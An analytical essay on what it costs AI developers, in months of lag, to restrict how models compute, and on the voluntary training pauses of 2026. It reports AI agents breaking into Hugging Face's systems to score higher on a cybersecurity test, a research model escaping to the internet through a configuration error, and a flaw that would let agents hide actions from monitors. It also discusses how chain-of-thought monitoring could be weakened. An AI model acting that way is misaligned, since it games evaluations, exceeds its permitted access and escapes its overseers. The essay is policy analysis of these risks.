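Competitors in AI usually describe their positions in months, so it helps to convert the capability cost into a delay. Suppose a restriction means that a developer needs *c* times as much compute to reach a given standard. With the same compute as its rivals, the restricted developer performs like an unrestricted one with 1/*c* as much. If the compute behind leading models grows *g*-fold each year, the leaders were at that level *t* years ago, where *g*^*t* = *c*. The lag is therefore

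*t* = ln *c* / ln *g* years.

If *c* is 10 and *g* is 5, the lag is 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Fivefold annual growth is an assumption, at the upper end of the four- to fivefold range that Epoch AI estimated in 2024 for the training compute of leading models.

| Compute multiplier | Where it might come from | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Invented | 6 weeks |
| 2 | Invented | 5 months |
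| 10 | Invented | 17 months |
| 34 | Replacing a 64-node search in Hex | 26 months |
| 200 | Replacing a 512-node search in Hex | 40 months |

Jones's figures come from a single game, Hex, and nobody knows *c* for a language model without internal search. The lag also depends on *g*. If compute grew only threefold a year, a multiplier of 10 would mean a lag of 25 months. Better training methods shorten the lag, because the restricted developer can use today's methods and the leaders of 17 months ago couldn't. If better methods were worth threefold a year on top of fivefold growth in compute, effective growth would be fifteenfold and the lag would fall to about 10 months. But many recent improvements are in extended reasoning, which a developer under a strict ban couldn't use.

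The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives some sense of scale. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

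A developer with a 17-month lag would therefore be about 13 months behind models that customers can download for free. To match the open models, it would need a restriction with a *c* of about 1.7. Open models keep their users partly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A restricted model would have to attract customers through its safety, and customers can't easily see how a network computes its answers.

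The formula fails where extra compute can't make up for the loss. Under a cap on depth, some planning problems may be unsolvable by any network of feasible size, and for those the lag never ends. The formula also treats *c* as a constant. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, the extra training needed to do without search rose from about three times the budget to about 200 times as the environment became more varied. If real tasks behave like that, the lag would grow from 8 months to more than three years as developers moved to more varied work.

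### How fast rivals adopted extended reasoning

Within about five months of OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, four of its competitors had also trained models to reason at length.

| Developer | First widely available reasoning model | Released | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
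| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |

Earlier advances had taken longer to spread. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open model, Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. The same analysis calls DeepSeek-R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. By the spring of 2025, a developer who had refused on principle to use extended reasoning would have been nearly alone among the leaders and competing with a free model that used it.

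The speed with which developers adopted extended reasoning shows how little time there would be to persuade others to join a restriction once one company had shown that the forbidden method works. It doesn't prove that extended reasoning was indispensable, because the method was also easy to add to an existing model with further training.

Many users nevertheless do without extended reasoning when they have the choice. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The increase followed the launch of GPT-5, which came with a router that chose a fast model or a reasoning model for each question. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had removed the router for most users and made the fast model the default on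 its free and cheapest plans.

For everyday questions, then, a quick and cheap answer is often good enough, so a restriction would do the least harm in this part of the market. The same probably applies to work such as sorting messages or checking posts against a set of rules, where each answer is worth a fraction of a cent. But the companies that serve these users also sell extended reasoning to programmers and researchers, and a developer who offered only direct answers would be left with the users who pay least. Direct answers aren't always cheaper either, because an agent with its reasoning turned off may take many more actions, as Sun and colleagues found.

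### Keeping the reasoning readable

The effort to keep computation in text that people can read is the closest thing to a restriction on where computation happens. It excludes latent reasoning but, unlike a ban on extended reasoning, allows a model to compute for any length of time, provided it writes down the steps.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, explained that monitors can search a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. The paper warned that this opportunity might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. That is a weak request, since a developer can consider the effect and go ahead anyway.

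OpenAI has since come to rely on this kind of monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed more monitoring of chains of thought among the company's new safeguards. In November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI therefore has its own reason to keep the reasoning readable until it has a better safeguard.

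So far, developers have probably given up little capability by keeping their models' reasoning readable, because written reasoning has been the most successful way to add computation and latent reasoning has matched it only in fairly small models. Competition will put more pressure on a restriction if latent reasoning starts to outperform written reasoning in frontier models. The LoopCoder results suggest that developers may be tempted to add loops before then, since a loop improved a model more when the model also wrote out its reasoning.

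A developer can also follow the rule exactly while monitors see less of the model's reasoning. As forward passes become more capable, a model needs to write down fewer of its steps. Astra, for example, can do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5 could. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the trend to continue, and in a November 2026 post he predicted "further degradation" in the main methods of checking whether models are aligned (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

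Readable text also helps only if monitors see it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

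### What developers gave up in 2026

Developers voluntarily accepted several kinds of alignment tax in 2026, after one of them had weakened its commitment to do so. Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

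Anthropic did hold back a model in the same period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had withheld Mythos between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

The first pauses in training followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also halted some of its riskier training for several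 weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after the company had used teams of agents to look for other ways out and repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. It kept its models' training cut off from the internet even after the pause ended. Of these cases, that cutoff comes closest to a lasting restriction, but it limits what a model can reach, not how it computes.

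On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced another delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

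We can use the lag formula to find the permanent compute multiplier that would delay a developer as long as each step does. The figures again assume that compute grows fivefold each year.

| Step | Length | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.05 |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capability research | 14 days | 1.06 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.2 |
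| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months | 1.7 |

These multipliers probably overstate the sacrifice, because the table treats each step as if all progress had stopped. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, which made up for part of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The 14-day rule exempts research on safety and security. The Mythos delay affected the release of a finished model, so Anthropic lost sales and publicity but could keep developing its successor. But the table also omits the dozens of engineers Anthropic has moved from capability work to safety and security, and the more than 100 other employees it is moving.

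Tech Trenches doubts that the pretraining delay hurt Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. It released new models on September 22 and November 9, so customers had little to complain about. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

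### From a short pause to a permanent restriction

These cases show that leading developers will accept delays of days or weeks, and in one case months. A restriction on search with a multiplier of 1.2 would set a developer back by about as much as Anthropic's pretraining delay did. A multiplier of 10 would set a developer back permanently, by about four times the longest delay in the table.

A pause also has a purpose that a permanent restriction lacks. OpenAI used its September pause to find and repair flaws that agents could have used to escape, and Anthropic is using its delay to make its weights harder to steal. Both companies benefit whatever their rivals do, because a break-in or a theft would hurt them first. They can resume development at full pace once the repairs are done. A developer that permanently gave up internal search would have no such end date, and its loss would be greatest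 when a rival's system that uses internal search had just taken over a valuable kind of work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By the lag formula, a restriction that only American companies observed would erase that lead if its multiplier were somewhere between 2.2 and 5.

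Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" gives some reason to think that a safety practice can spread without a law. When a job candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but considers the opposite effect strong.

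This could work for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as publishing risk reports. It is less promising for a restriction that makes the product worse, because the same candidates also want to work on the best models. Amodei himself calls a full stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A ban on internal search is a smaller step, but if it reduced capability enough, the same objection would apply.

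### Low cost, common rules and a way to check

A restriction would be most likely to last if it barely reduced performance on the tasks that customers pay most for. The average loss across all tasks matters less. A ban that left everyday chat unaffected but made models worse at programming and research would weaken them at the work where developers compete hardest. Safety researchers could help by finding ways to reduce the loss, for example by replacing search inside the network with hand-written search that people can inspect.

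If a restriction substantially reduced capability, competitors would have to adopt it together. Many people in the industry think the same about slowing down in general. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fudan University describes a proposal for a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance. On this reasoning, a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI much safer.

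On September 12, the four biggest American laboratories endorsed the principle of a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Eleven weeks after the endorsements, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan.

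Amodei's November essay asks Congress for such rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. By the lag formula, that delay is comparable to a multiplier of 1.3 to 1.5. Every American company would have to wait, so none would lose ground to another. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses with small custom models can't. His objection would apply more strongly to a ban on internal search, because someone would have to inspect the inside of every network the ban covered.

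National rules might not be enough either. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A permanent restriction would need one even more, unless it barely reduced capability.

A common rule also needs a measurement that competitors trust, and Pachocki's proposal shows how hard one is to find. He suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity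 Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal leaves open how anyone would measure whether a model had reached the limits and who would verify it.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with an average logarithmic loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. A rule that forbids a loss below 0.7 per token would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim makes this objection and notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Developers could avoid the problem by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

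A limit on perplexity would be a particularly poor way to restrict search. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself points out that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. A company at the limit could therefore keep adding test-time compute, because the limit would restrict what the network learns in pretraining but not the search it does in its written reasoning.

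Inspectors would need deep access to check a ban on internal search, and companies have been reluctant to give it. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits them with letting evaluators in but says the access falls short of that promise because the companies have intellectual property to protect. To look for search inside a network, inspectors would have to study its weights and activations, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Even with full access, current methods couldn't show that search was absent.

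A cap on serial depth would be much easier to check. If OpenAI's account of its models is right, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would also place little limit on what today's leading developers do now. They would mainly give up the option of building much deeper networks later, and competitors may find that easier to agree on than giving up something they already sell.
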